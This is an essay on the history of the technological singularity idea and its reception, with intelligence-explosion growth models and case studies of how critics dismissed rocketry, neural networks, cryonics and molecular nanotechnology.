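# How the Public and the Press Received the Singularity Idea, from the Margin to the Mainstream

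## What the singularity idea claims and who first held it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which intelligence greater than human drives technological change so fast, or in such strange directions, that people can no longer foresee it. Most versions rest on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps design a better one. The expected result is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the first versions of the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. For a long time a small group of futurists took it seriously, while many of the scientists and journalists who noticed it made fun of it. By late 2026, governments and the heads of leading AI laboratories were discussing it in public. People who mocked the idea and people who believed it have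 often meant different things by the word, so a history of its reception has to begin with what the early authors wrote.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did much to shape the electronic computer. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years, recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster, as if heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. Von Neumann had died in February 1957, so he could not correct Ulam's paraphrase. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence and did not mention intelligent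 machines in it.

The idea that machines would bring about the singularity came from the British statistician I. J. Good. His long and openly speculative paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, probably with a very large artificial neural network. No one did, but as far as anyone can tell now, he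 was on the right track about the network.

Good's paper also records an early dismissal by B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He argued that if a machine of ordinary intelligence could be built, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one, though he gave no reason for the factor of two. He found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made this point. His references support that observation, since all three works he cited for the idea were his own.

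Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence, first briefly in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 and then in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium that a NASA research centre helped to sponsor. The 1993 paper contains the statement of the idea that most later writers quote. Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called the event a singularity because, once it arrives, "our models must be discarded" and different rules apply.

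Vinge based his date mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so he gave specific years to keep his own forecast from always being thirty years away. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. If the forecast failed, he expected that hardware progress would have leveled off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, leaving the world with very powerful machines that never became conscious.

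Vinge distinguished his view from those of both predecessors. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought Good had described the runaway but not its worst consequence, that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. He also predicted that critics of machine intelligence would "have good press" for a while, because the hardware would remain too weak to prove them wrong, and that the idea would eventually become commonplace.

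### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and one of the idea's most energetic advocates, grew tired of hearing people treat several different claims about the singularity as one. In a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the claims into three schools, each with a modest and a strong version.

*Accelerating change* is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology changes faster and faster because each advance helps produce the next. His 2005 book brought the subject to a wide audience. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* contrasts this claim with what Kurzweil called the "intuitive linear" view, on which people expect the coming decades to add about as much as the past ones did. He argued that measures such as computing power instead multiply by a constant factor in each period. In the strong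 version of the claim, the curves are so smooth that a forecaster can predict when inventions will arrive, including human-level AI. The acceleration does not depend on a machine smarter than its makers.

*The event horizon* is Vinge's claim about the limits of forecasting. It holds that once minds smarter than ours are shaping events, the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. The strong version holds that we can predict nothing about that future, since to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. This goes too far, because a poor player can predict with confidence that Deep Blue will win without foreseeing its moves. Taken literally, the strong version would also make it pointless to work for a good outcome, because nobody could connect present choices with later results.

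The *intelligence explosion* is the version of the idea that Good and Yudkowsky held. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can improve intelligence, each can keep improving the other. Yudkowsky compared the strong form of this claim to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process would not have to follow a smooth curve, and it could begin after years of slow progress.

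Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions support one another but the strong ones conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. If superhuman AI arrives before then, this forecast assumes that the world will still be predictable afterward, and that chip-making will keep the same pace even when the designers think far faster than human engineers.

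The distinction also matters for judging critics. A slowdown in Moore's law undermines Kurzweil's dates but not Good's argument. Evidence that research gets harder as it advances weakens Good's argument but has little bearing on whether anyone could predict the behaviour of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky also complained of a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", which he thought people invented after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. In this version, the singularity is a geek religion whose followers expect some huge, unspecified event.

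### How long each step takes

The explosion claim depends on how much faster each AI generation designs its successor than the previous generation did. Suppose the first generation able to do the work takes 24 months, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The steps then last 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 48 months, however many there are. If every step instead takes 24 months, ten steps take 20 years, and the total grows without limit as more steps are added. In general, if each step takes *q* times as long as the previous one, the whole series fits within 24/(1 − *q*) months when *q* is below 1, and has no limit when *q* is 1 or more.

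| Steps completed | Months elapsed, *q* = 0.5 | Months elapsed, *q* = 1 | Months elapsed, *q* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 48 | 54 |
| 3 | 42 | 72 | 91.5 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 120 | 197 |
| 10 | just under 48 | 240 | 798 |

The halving example goes back to an argument on an internet mailing list in November 1996. Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, started from the rule of thumb that computer power doubles every two years, and supposed that the researchers behind the doubling were programs running on those computers. After one doubling, they do two years of thinking in one calendar year, and after the next, they do it in six months. Computer power therefore "goes to infinity" four years after the researchers reach human equivalence.

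Yudkowsky was answering Robin Hanson, later an economist, who had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take *longer* over each step. Hanson wrote that nobody knew enough to rule this out. Yudkowsky's reply does not answer him, because it fixes the thinking time per doubling at two years and so assumes that the difficulty stays constant, which was the point in dispute. If each doubling instead takes twice as much thinking as the last, the added difficulty cancels the extra speed, every step takes 24 months, and *q* is 1. If each takes one and a half times as much thinking, *q* is 0.75 and the series still ends within 96 months. Another member of the list, Leitl (1996), disputed the starting assumption, writing that hardware was already close to saturation, memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and progress came in jumps.

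No real process could keep halving the duration of its steps for long. In the example, the twentieth step would last about two minutes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity to reach infinity; the models are meant to fit part of the curve, before a limit takes over. Ord also shows that if each step takes the same time, the curve does not reach infinity at any date, however large the improvement at each step. A *q* of 1 therefore excludes a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it does not guarantee a calm future, because growth can still be faster than exponential.

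Much of the later dispute concerns this ratio under other names. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues use *r*, the returns to research effort, to compare the growth of the automated research workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. If a "step" means a doubling in the efficiency of AI software, an *r* above 1 corresponds to a *q* below 1.

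*r* could be low because each idea can be found only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that has already been made. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They come from historical data on three subfields of AI, which Chan and colleagues warn are limited. The estimates also assume that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows it down. Training runs can now take three months or more, which is already longer than the fifth step in the halving example.

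Sceptics argue that progress is getting more expensive. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), annual research spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. The paper treats this as a refutation of Good, but the evidence is weaker than that. Scores on a test with a maximum of 100 must rise more slowly near the top. An explosion also remains possible when each step takes more effort than the last, provided research capacity grows faster than the effort needed, as in the case above, where each doubling took 50% more thinking than the one before.

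### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

The list on which Hanson, Leitl and Yudkowsky argued belonged to the Extropians, a mostly American circle of technological optimists with a strong libertarian streak. The group had gathered around the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More and Tom Bell started in 1988 and named as an opposite to entropy. Longer lives, nanotechnology and copying minds into computers were ordinary topics there. The 1996 exchange reads like a quarrel, though outsiders could easily mistake the Extropians for a religious group. The doubt Hanson raised in the exchange is still central to the technical argument. The Extropians also disagreed about what "singularity" meant. Their old FAQ defined it as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow down. Yudkowsky objected that this definition came with no argument.

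Mark Potts, an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity. The word soon came to mean someone who also works to bring a singularity about or make it safe. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote a statement of singularitarian principles, which described the singularity as a possible and beneficial event, secular and non-mystical, that its supporters should work towards. The same year he and the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit renamed MIRI in 2013. Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten superintelligence, but within months he began to worry that great intelligence would not bring benevolence with it, and he turned to designing AI that would be friendly to humans. He had no degree and the institute belonged to no university, and critics could hold both facts against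 the idea without addressing its argument.

### Terms for describing the reception

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn named that kind of criticism "boundary-work", the effort by which scientists separate science from what they regard as non-science, and so decide who may speak for a field. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science differently depending on his opponent. He stressed its usefulness and its basis in experiment when arguing against the clergy, and theory and knowledge for its own sake when arguing against engineers. A scientist who dismisses Good's idea as science fiction is doing boundary-work, while one who answers it with figures on research productivity is disputing the claim. The term does not imply that the scientist is mistaken, since astronomers are right to do boundary-work against astrology.

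Much of this happens in para-scientific media, publications between research journals and the general press, such as *IEEE Spectrum* for engineers or *Chemical and Engineering News* for chemists. Experts write there for both colleagues and outsiders. They keep their professional standing but do not have to give the full argument that a journal's referees would demand.

A frame is the angle from which someone tells a story, and it emphasizes some features and judgments over others. A reporter could present Vinge's essay as either a forecast about computing or the creed of an odd subculture without getting any facts wrong.

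Finally, "mainstream" has four senses that are easy to confuse: widely known, seriously discussed, widely believed, and acted upon. An idea can be widely known because comedians joke about it. Specialists can seriously discuss a possibility for years without the public hearing of it. A government can act on a possibility that most of its citizens think unlikely, as governments do when they track asteroids. Vinge predicted that the singularity would become a commonplace, meaning that people would know of it, though they might still think it absurd.

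## How earlier technology movements were dismissed: rockets, neural networks, cryonics and nanotechnology

Vinge predicted that critics of machine intelligence would get good press until the hardware proved them wrong. His forecast follows a familiar story in which a few enthusiasts make a large claim, respectable people laugh, and the enthusiasts turn out to be right. The usual example is Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer. Rocketry fits the story fairly well, and so do neural networks. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, so far does not. Molecular nanotechnology, which shared many people and hopes with the early singularity circle, is still unsettled forty years after it began. It is also the best-studied case of scientists adopting a movement's name while shutting out its members.

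### Rocketry

In January 1920 the Smithsonian Institution published a treatise by Goddard, a physics professor at Clark University in Massachusetts, along with a press release that mentioned the moon. The treatise was mostly formulas and test results for rockets meant to study the upper atmosphere. As an exercise, Goddard also calculated how heavy a rocket would have to be at launch to send one pound fast enough to escape Earth's gravity. He suggested proving the feat with an unmanned rocket that would explode flash powder on the dark surface of the new moon, where a powerful telescope might pick up the light.

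Most newspapers were intensely curious and a few ran cartoons, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*. The best-remembered attack came from an editorial writer at the *New York Times* on January 13, who believed that a rocket needs air to push against. He wrote that Goddard seemed to "lack the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". In a longer extract in Gruntman's *Robert H. Goddard Story*, the writer added that Jules Verne had made the same mistake, but called it pardonable in a novelist. The editorial writer was wrong because a rocket throws gas out backwards and the gas pushes the rocket forwards, with or without air around it. Goddard had confirmed this in a vacuum in 1916 and included the results in his treatise.

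Goddard was secretive before the press mocked him, although Gruntman blames the press for making him so, to the detriment of American rocketry. The mockery did affect him, but he had already been telling people only that he was doing upper-atmosphere research, and he wrote up his results reluctantly, when a colleague pressed him. He flew the world's first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926 and didn't announce it for ten years. Friendly publicity didn't help him much either. More than a hundred people volunteered over the years to ride in his rocket, and he complained that he would rather have had money.

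Amateur societies for spaceflight formed in Germany in 1927, the United States in 1930 and Britain in 1933. The American Interplanetary Society renamed itself the American Rocket Society in 1934 to lessen public ridicule, according to Michaud's *Reaching for the High Frontier* (1986). The ridicule lasted into the 1950s. When the astronomer Richard Woolley arrived in London in the first days of 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, reporters asked him about interplanetary travel. "It's utter bilge," he said, as Time reported in *Utter Bilge?*. Pharos (1956), a columnist in *The Spectator*, thought Woolley deserved a medal and wished he had told the enthusiasts to take up model yachting.

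The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, 21 months later, and writers have quoted Woolley ever since as the expert who thought spaceflight impossible, though he objected to the expense. In the longer quotation that Watson gives in *Reaching for the Stars*, Woolley doubts that anyone will ever put up enough money, and says that spending the same sum on astronomical equipment would teach us more about the universe. Dworetsky, of University College London, pointed out in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that Woolley knew about the plans to launch small satellites and had compared the price of a moon trip to that of a major war. Woolley was right that the price would be enormous, but he did not foresee that a government would pay it for prestige. Michaud puts Project Apollo at $82 billion in 1983 prices, and at its peak NASA employed over 400,000 people, directly or through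 contractors.

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge argued in *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976), and again in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (2002), that ordinary commercial, military and scientific motives were not enough to explain why governments paid for spaceflight. Isolated thinkers such as Goddard and the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky developed the idea, and volunteers formed societies around it. Wernher von Braun in Germany and Sergei Korolev in the Soviet Union then took the movement on what Bainbridge calls a military detour, selling rockets to their governments as weapons although their own aim was to reach space. Other historians have since given more weight to the German war machine and to Soviet technocracy. Bainbridge replies that they are describing later phases, and that the movement was crucial at the beginning.

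Michaud's history is consistent with both views. The rocket societies produced a small body of experts and a public half ready to believe them, but they could not afford the technology, and officials tended to call the idea fantastic or irrelevant until rockets could carry warheads. The enthusiasts found customers who wanted rockets as weapons rather than for spaceflight, but they did not persuade the scoffers.

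On July 17, 1969, with Apollo 11 on its way to the moon, the *Times* printed a correction acknowledging that a rocket can function in a vacuum and regretting the error. Gruntman objects that the wording implies the physics was settled only after 1920, but since the correction credits the findings to Isaac Newton, it reads more like a joke. Spaceflight still fell short of the early societies' hope that people would live on other planets. Bainbridge noted in 2002 that nobody had left low Earth orbit since 1972. The share of Americans who wanted more money for space rose from 7.8% in 1973 to 10.8% in 1998. He calculated that at that rate they would become a majority in about 2325, though he did not mean the projection seriously.

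### Neural networks

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron, a network of simple units that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The US Navy paid for the work. After a press demonstration that July, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt did have a real result, which was that his learning rule will find connection strengths that solve a sorting problem if any exist.

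Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led a rival approach to AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked which problems a perceptron can solve with the right weights. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that no weights work for many problems that look simple. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. In the smallest example, there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the perceptron should answer yes only when exactly one of them is 1. Each weight must exceed *t*, since either input alone has to be enough. The threshold cannot be negative, since the perceptron must answer no when both inputs are 0. But two weights that each exceed *t* add up to more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron also answers yes when both inputs are 1.

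A network with a middle layer of units solves the problem easily. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody then had a good way to train the middle layer, and they judged that work on such networks would be sterile. They called this judgment intuitive and had not proved it. Papert later admitted that some hostility had gone into the project, because he and Minsky thought the perceptron was drawing away money and talent.

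The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of those involved and published a study in 1996 that tested what he called the official history, in which Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks could not progress and researchers therefore gave them up. He found that people had claimed the proofs showed more than they did. Drafts of the arguments had circulated for years before the book came out, and Rosenblatt's side knew about the limits of single-layer machines and had tried without success to train deeper ones. Meanwhile, symbolic AI, which programs a computer with explicit rules, was becoming established in the best-funded laboratories. Its success did as much as the proofs to end the controversy, but the official history then made the outcome look like a matter of logic. Several researchers kept working on neural networks, often in psychology or neuroscience departments or outside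 the United States.

It is hard to say how many years this hostility delayed neural networks. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Paul Werbos described a way to train middle layers in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method, backpropagation, in 1986. Interest rose, then fell again in the 1990s. In a less hostile climate someone might well have combined these ideas sooner, but the breakthrough also needed hardware and data that did not exist in 1970. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used graphics chips to train a deep network on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its error rate in an image recognition contest was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Hinton and John Hopfield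 received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

The theorems Minsky and Papert published in 1969 are still true, but people acted on the accompanying forecast, which was badly wrong.

### Cryonics

The American physics teacher Robert Ettinger popularised cryonics with *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), and the first person was frozen in 1967. Supporters propose to cool people to the temperature of liquid nitrogen soon after legal death and store them until medicine can repair both what killed them and the damage from cooling. Nobody claims they can make these repairs today.

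Cryonics met its sharpest rejection from cryobiologists, the specialists closest to the subject. Members of the Society for Cryobiology study how to preserve cells, embryos and tissues in the cold, and they knew how much ice damages anything larger. In 1982 the society adopted a bylaw that allowed it to refuse or expel anyone who took part in freezing dead people in anticipation of reviving them. This was boundary-work in a literal sense, because the rule decided who could belong. It left cryonicists to do research among themselves at their own expense, and gave cryobiologists with a private interest in cryonics good reason to keep quiet. The society has since softened its language, saying in a later position statement that it respects people's freedom to choose cryonics but considers the choice an act of speculation or hope that lies outside science.

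The underlying science has advanced. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota reported that it had stored rat kidneys in a glassy, ice-free state for up to 100 days, then warmed them and transplanted them into rats, which lived on them. This is far short of preserving a brain, and no one has revived a frozen person. The claim that some future technology could do so is also hard to test, because failure today does not refute it.

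### Nanotechnology: what Drexler proposed

K. Eric Drexler gave cryonicists an idea of how frozen bodies might be repaired. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described assemblers, devices that would build things by placing reactive molecules in chosen positions. Assemblers could make more assemblers, so production would become very cheap, and tiny machines could mend damaged cells. The book also describes the scenario that became known as "gray goo", in which replicating machines consume everything on Earth. Drexler was then a research affiliate of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Marvin Minsky wrote the foreword. Also in 1986, Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the public for the technology. In 1992 he published *Nanosystems*, a technical treatment full of calculations.

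*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces the idea's history from 1986 to 2005, using 16 interviews, 327 news items, 12 congressional hearings and the back issues of Foresight's newsletter and the journal *Science*. Granqvist and Laurila found that in the early years the American press mostly repeated Drexler's version, often in reviews of science-fiction novels. The few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology thought it was science fiction. But some liked the word, and as early as 1987 a British government laboratory was using it for any work at a scale of 0.1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). That definition covered much of existing physics and chemistry and did not require assemblers.

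Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, did the most to make the word "nanotechnology" respectable. He read Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later said it triggered his interest in the field. Toumey (2005), in *Apostolic Succession*, repeats an account that Smalley described himself as "a fan of Eric" and gave copies of Drexler's books to decision-makers at Rice. Smalley's 1996 Nobel Prize was for discovering a form of carbon in 1985, before he read the book, so Toumey goes too far in adding that this interest led to the prize.

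In 1996 Gary Stix, a staff writer at *Scientific American*, published a long and unfriendly article on Drexler and his followers. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, treats it as an attempt to police what counts as science. Stix compared Drexler's writing to the romances of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells and placed real nanotechnology in laboratories. The *Times* had already invoked Verne in 1920. The comparison raised a serious question about whether calculations for machines that no one can yet build count as science. Drexler thought they did, and many experimentalists disagreed. López adds that mainstream researchers also used science-fiction devices, promising to rebuild the world atom by atom while admitting that they could make only rudimentary structures.

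Those promises helped to raise money. One lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that physicists and engineers had watched Congress set out to double the biomedical research budget while their own funding stagnated, and that nanotechnology was a way to get politicians excited about physics and engineering. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar programme. A physicist who had been involved said researchers had hyped the subject "way beyond Drexler" to get the programme.

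The dangers Drexler had described then became a liability. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, and in 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a bestselling thriller about an escaped swarm of nanomachines. Scientists had recently seen European consumers turn against genetically modified food. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, told *Science* in 2000 that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe". Smalley led this separation and offered a technical argument for it.

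### Fat fingers, sticky fingers

Smalley set out the argument in *Scientific American* in September 2001. To make a chemical bond in a chosen place, an assembler would have to control both the atom it is adding and the atoms around the site, since all of them shift during a reaction. This would take several fingers, which are themselves made of atoms and so would be too fat to all fit in a space about a nanometre across. They would also be too sticky, because an atom bonded to a finger tightly enough to be carried would not come off when needed.

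Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule by a handle and move it to the right spot. The molecule's atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules in cells, also work without fingers.

The trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* built a cover feature around that letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters, two from each man. Smalley began by apologising if he had misrepresented Drexler and thanking him for the book. He then argued that enzymes need water and so cannot make anything that is unstable in it, and that biology has never produced a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. An assembler that worked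 like an enzyme would have the same limits, he wrote, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry nobody knows.

The claim that enzymes need water was overstated, since the chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that many enzymes work in organic solvents with only traces of it. Drexler did not make this point in his reply and argued from engineering instead. His nanofactories would contain no enzymes or cells. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together in a vacuum, and keeping them apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, a designer would choose different conditions or a different product.

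Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. Pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the one you want, because the atoms have to move along a particular path through a space of many dimensions and a robot arm controls only a few of them. Drexler could always choose another reaction, but Smalley had seen no convincing argument that the reactions that work reliably make up anything but "a very, very short list". This was a definite, testable claim about chemistry. His worst argument, in the same letter, was that Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy was a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him. He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," citing a visit to some Houston schools where nearly half of the thirty best student essays on nanotechnology had assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

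By the end of their debate, Drexler and Smalley were closer than they sounded. Neither believed in mechanical fingers that pick up single atoms, and both accepted that molecules react when a machine pushes them together. They disagreed about how many useful reactions a machine can control by position alone. Drexler had calculations but no experiments, while Smalley relied on his experience as a chemist of how reactions go wrong.

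### What the dismissal cost Drexler

While the letters were being prepared, Congress was finishing a bill to spend nearly $3.7 billion on nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version had included a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for his programme, was technically feasible. The final version replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists could already do. A 2004 editorial in The New Atlantis that was sympathetic to Drexler reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, wrote that only bloggers and other "denizens of their mom's basements" believed in a plot.

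After the change, according to Hughes's *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin!*, a partisan report of a panel discussion, officials argued that Drexler could not have money for experiments without a feasibility study, or money for a feasibility study without experiments. Foresight received no federal funds. Peterson and Ray Kurzweil testified to Congress about the technology's risks in April 2003, but Granqvist and Laurila found no futurists at the initiative's workshop on the subject that December. Foresight began to play down self-replication and talk more about benefits. It had been changing its vocabulary for years, and in 1998 Peterson had predicted that it would "have to keep migrating" to new terms as people looking for funding took over the old ones.

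In *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a nanotechnology journalist wrote that Smalley had won in the public arena and that the journalist's own publication had helped by raising him "to the rank of the gods". In *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, however, Ralph Merkle counted eight readers' letters in a later issue of *Chemical & Engineering News*, of which five supported molecular manufacturing, two seemed sceptical and one was clearly opposed. Merkle was an ally of Drexler's, and people with a grievance write more letters, so the count shows only that molecular manufacturing had some support among the magazine's readers.

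### Who made it a duel?

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, asked why this exchange became *the* debate about nanotechnology, without trying to decide who was right. They reviewed the accepted accounts of the affair, then examined what each man was trying to gain, and then the role of the publications. They introduced the term "para-scientific media" for this study. Both men used the magazine to define what counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it, but Kaplan and Radin's main finding is that the magazine's staff also used the two men. Journalists and editors reduced many separate uncertainties about what nanotechnology could do to two opposed positions, which attracted readers and later influenced policy and research.

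The letters support this. In his introduction, Baum asks a yes-or-no question, whether assemblers are physically possible, while the remaining disagreement was about the length of a list of reactions. The influence on policy is harder to see here, because the exchange appeared on December 1, 2003, after members of the House had spoken on the bill on November 20. If journalism helped to remove the feasibility study, it must have been earlier journalism, such as the 2001 issue of *Scientific American*.

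A two-sided story also suited Drexler's supporters. In their version, a visionary founded the field and cautious chemists hijacked it to fund mundane products such as stain-resistant trousers, which were among the first products sold as nanotechnology. Richard Jones, a physicist who took part in the arguments, rejects this account in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011). He points out that most of the sciences involved were well developed before anyone called them nanotechnology. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used the word in 1974 for very precise machining. Physicists were already studying electrons in tiny structures, chemists were making particles of controlled size, and Britain had a government nanotechnology programme in 1988. When money arrived, researchers in these fields had every reason to adopt the label, but they brought their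 own ideas with them.

Jones thinks that fields with products also lent credibility to fields that had mostly promises, and gained some glamour in return. Molecular electronics, which aims to build circuits from single molecules, was one of the fields with mostly promises. Hopfield, the physicist who later shared the Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, wrote in 1992 that it suffered from "an excess of imagination and a deficiency of accomplishment".

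This is a good answer to the charge of theft, but it does not excuse the treatment of Drexler. Jones himself calls it a serious mistake to write Drexler out of the history, and he says scientists have mostly not examined the details of the technical work. That weakens a favourite argument of Drexler's defenders, that no critic had found a serious flaw in *Nanosystems*, since the lack of criticism is weak evidence if few qualified people looked.

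In 2006, the year after Smalley died, a committee of the US National Research Council considered molecular manufacturing as part of the review of the national initiative that the act required. It concluded that people could make the theoretical calculations but could not reliably predict what range of reactions, error rates or speeds such systems would achieve, or which research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments that connect with the theory. Drexler had asked for something similar in 2003, but the recommendation came without a programme to carry it out. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three builders of molecular machines, for work they had done mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, but no one has made a general-purpose assembler.

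### What the cases have in common

| Movement | Main objection | How the objection looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Rocketry, 1920 | A rocket cannot work in a vacuum | False, and the evidence was already in print |
| Rocketry, 1956 | No one will pay for a moon trip | Right about the expense, wrong about the will to pay |
| Neural networks | One layer cannot solve simple problems, and more layers will not help | The theorem holds, the forecast failed |
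| Cryonics | Freezing destroys large organs and no one can reverse it | Weaker for small organs, unanswered for people |
| Nanotechnology | Position alone cannot control enough reactions | Still open |

The critics' standing was a poor guide to whether they would be right. The least qualified of them, an anonymous editorial writer, made the worst mistake, but Minsky and Papert, who were among the best people in their field, were also wrong in part. The content of an objection is a better guide. The critics did well when they kept to what they could calculate or measure, such as the cost of a moon flight or the powers of a single-layer network, but badly when they predicted what other people would never pay for or invent.

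Several critics also had a stake in the outcome. Woolley wanted money for astronomical instruments, Minsky and Papert wanted it for symbolic AI, and Smalley feared for a programme he had helped create. These interests don't make their objections wrong, but they explain why the critics dismissed whole movements when their arguments applied to only some of the movements' claims.

Debate changed few minds in any of these cases. Opinion on rockets and neural networks shifted when someone built one that worked. Governments that wanted missiles funded the rockets, and the neural networks ran on graphics chips made for video games. Cryonics and nanotechnology have had no such demonstration. Even in those fields, exclusion worked better inside the profession than outside it. Granqvist and Laurila found that scientists could keep futurists away from grants and workshops but could not remove the futurist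 meaning of nanotechnology from public use, partly because the scientists had used the futurists' promises themselves.

### Why "they laughed at Goddard too" proves little

Anyone whose idea is ridiculed can cite the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard as a precedent. The astronomer Carl Sagan answered this argument in 1979 by noting that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. The argument also depends on which cases we remember.

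Suppose inventors propose 1,000 radical ideas, 50 of them sound, and critics ridicule 90% of the sound ideas and 90% of the unsound ones. A ridiculed idea then has a 5% chance of being sound (45 out of 900), the same as an idea picked at random, so ridicule is no evidence either way. Now suppose historians and journalists retell 30 of the 45 ridiculed successes, because a vindicated outcast makes a good story, but only 10 of the 855 failures. Their readers will see that 30 of 40 ridiculed ideas, or 75%, were right, and will conclude that ridicule is a good sign. These figures are invented, but the distortion appears whenever successes are more likely than failures to be recorded.

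People in a successful field also choose its origins in retrospect. Nanotechnologists of every kind trace their field to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman about manipulating matter atom by atom. Toumey searched for early citations of the talk and found three in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. He then wrote to the scientists behind the microscopes that made it possible to see and move single atoms. The four who replied said the talk had not influenced their work. Feynman's audience thought he was joking, but hardly anyone would know that now if the field had come to nothing.

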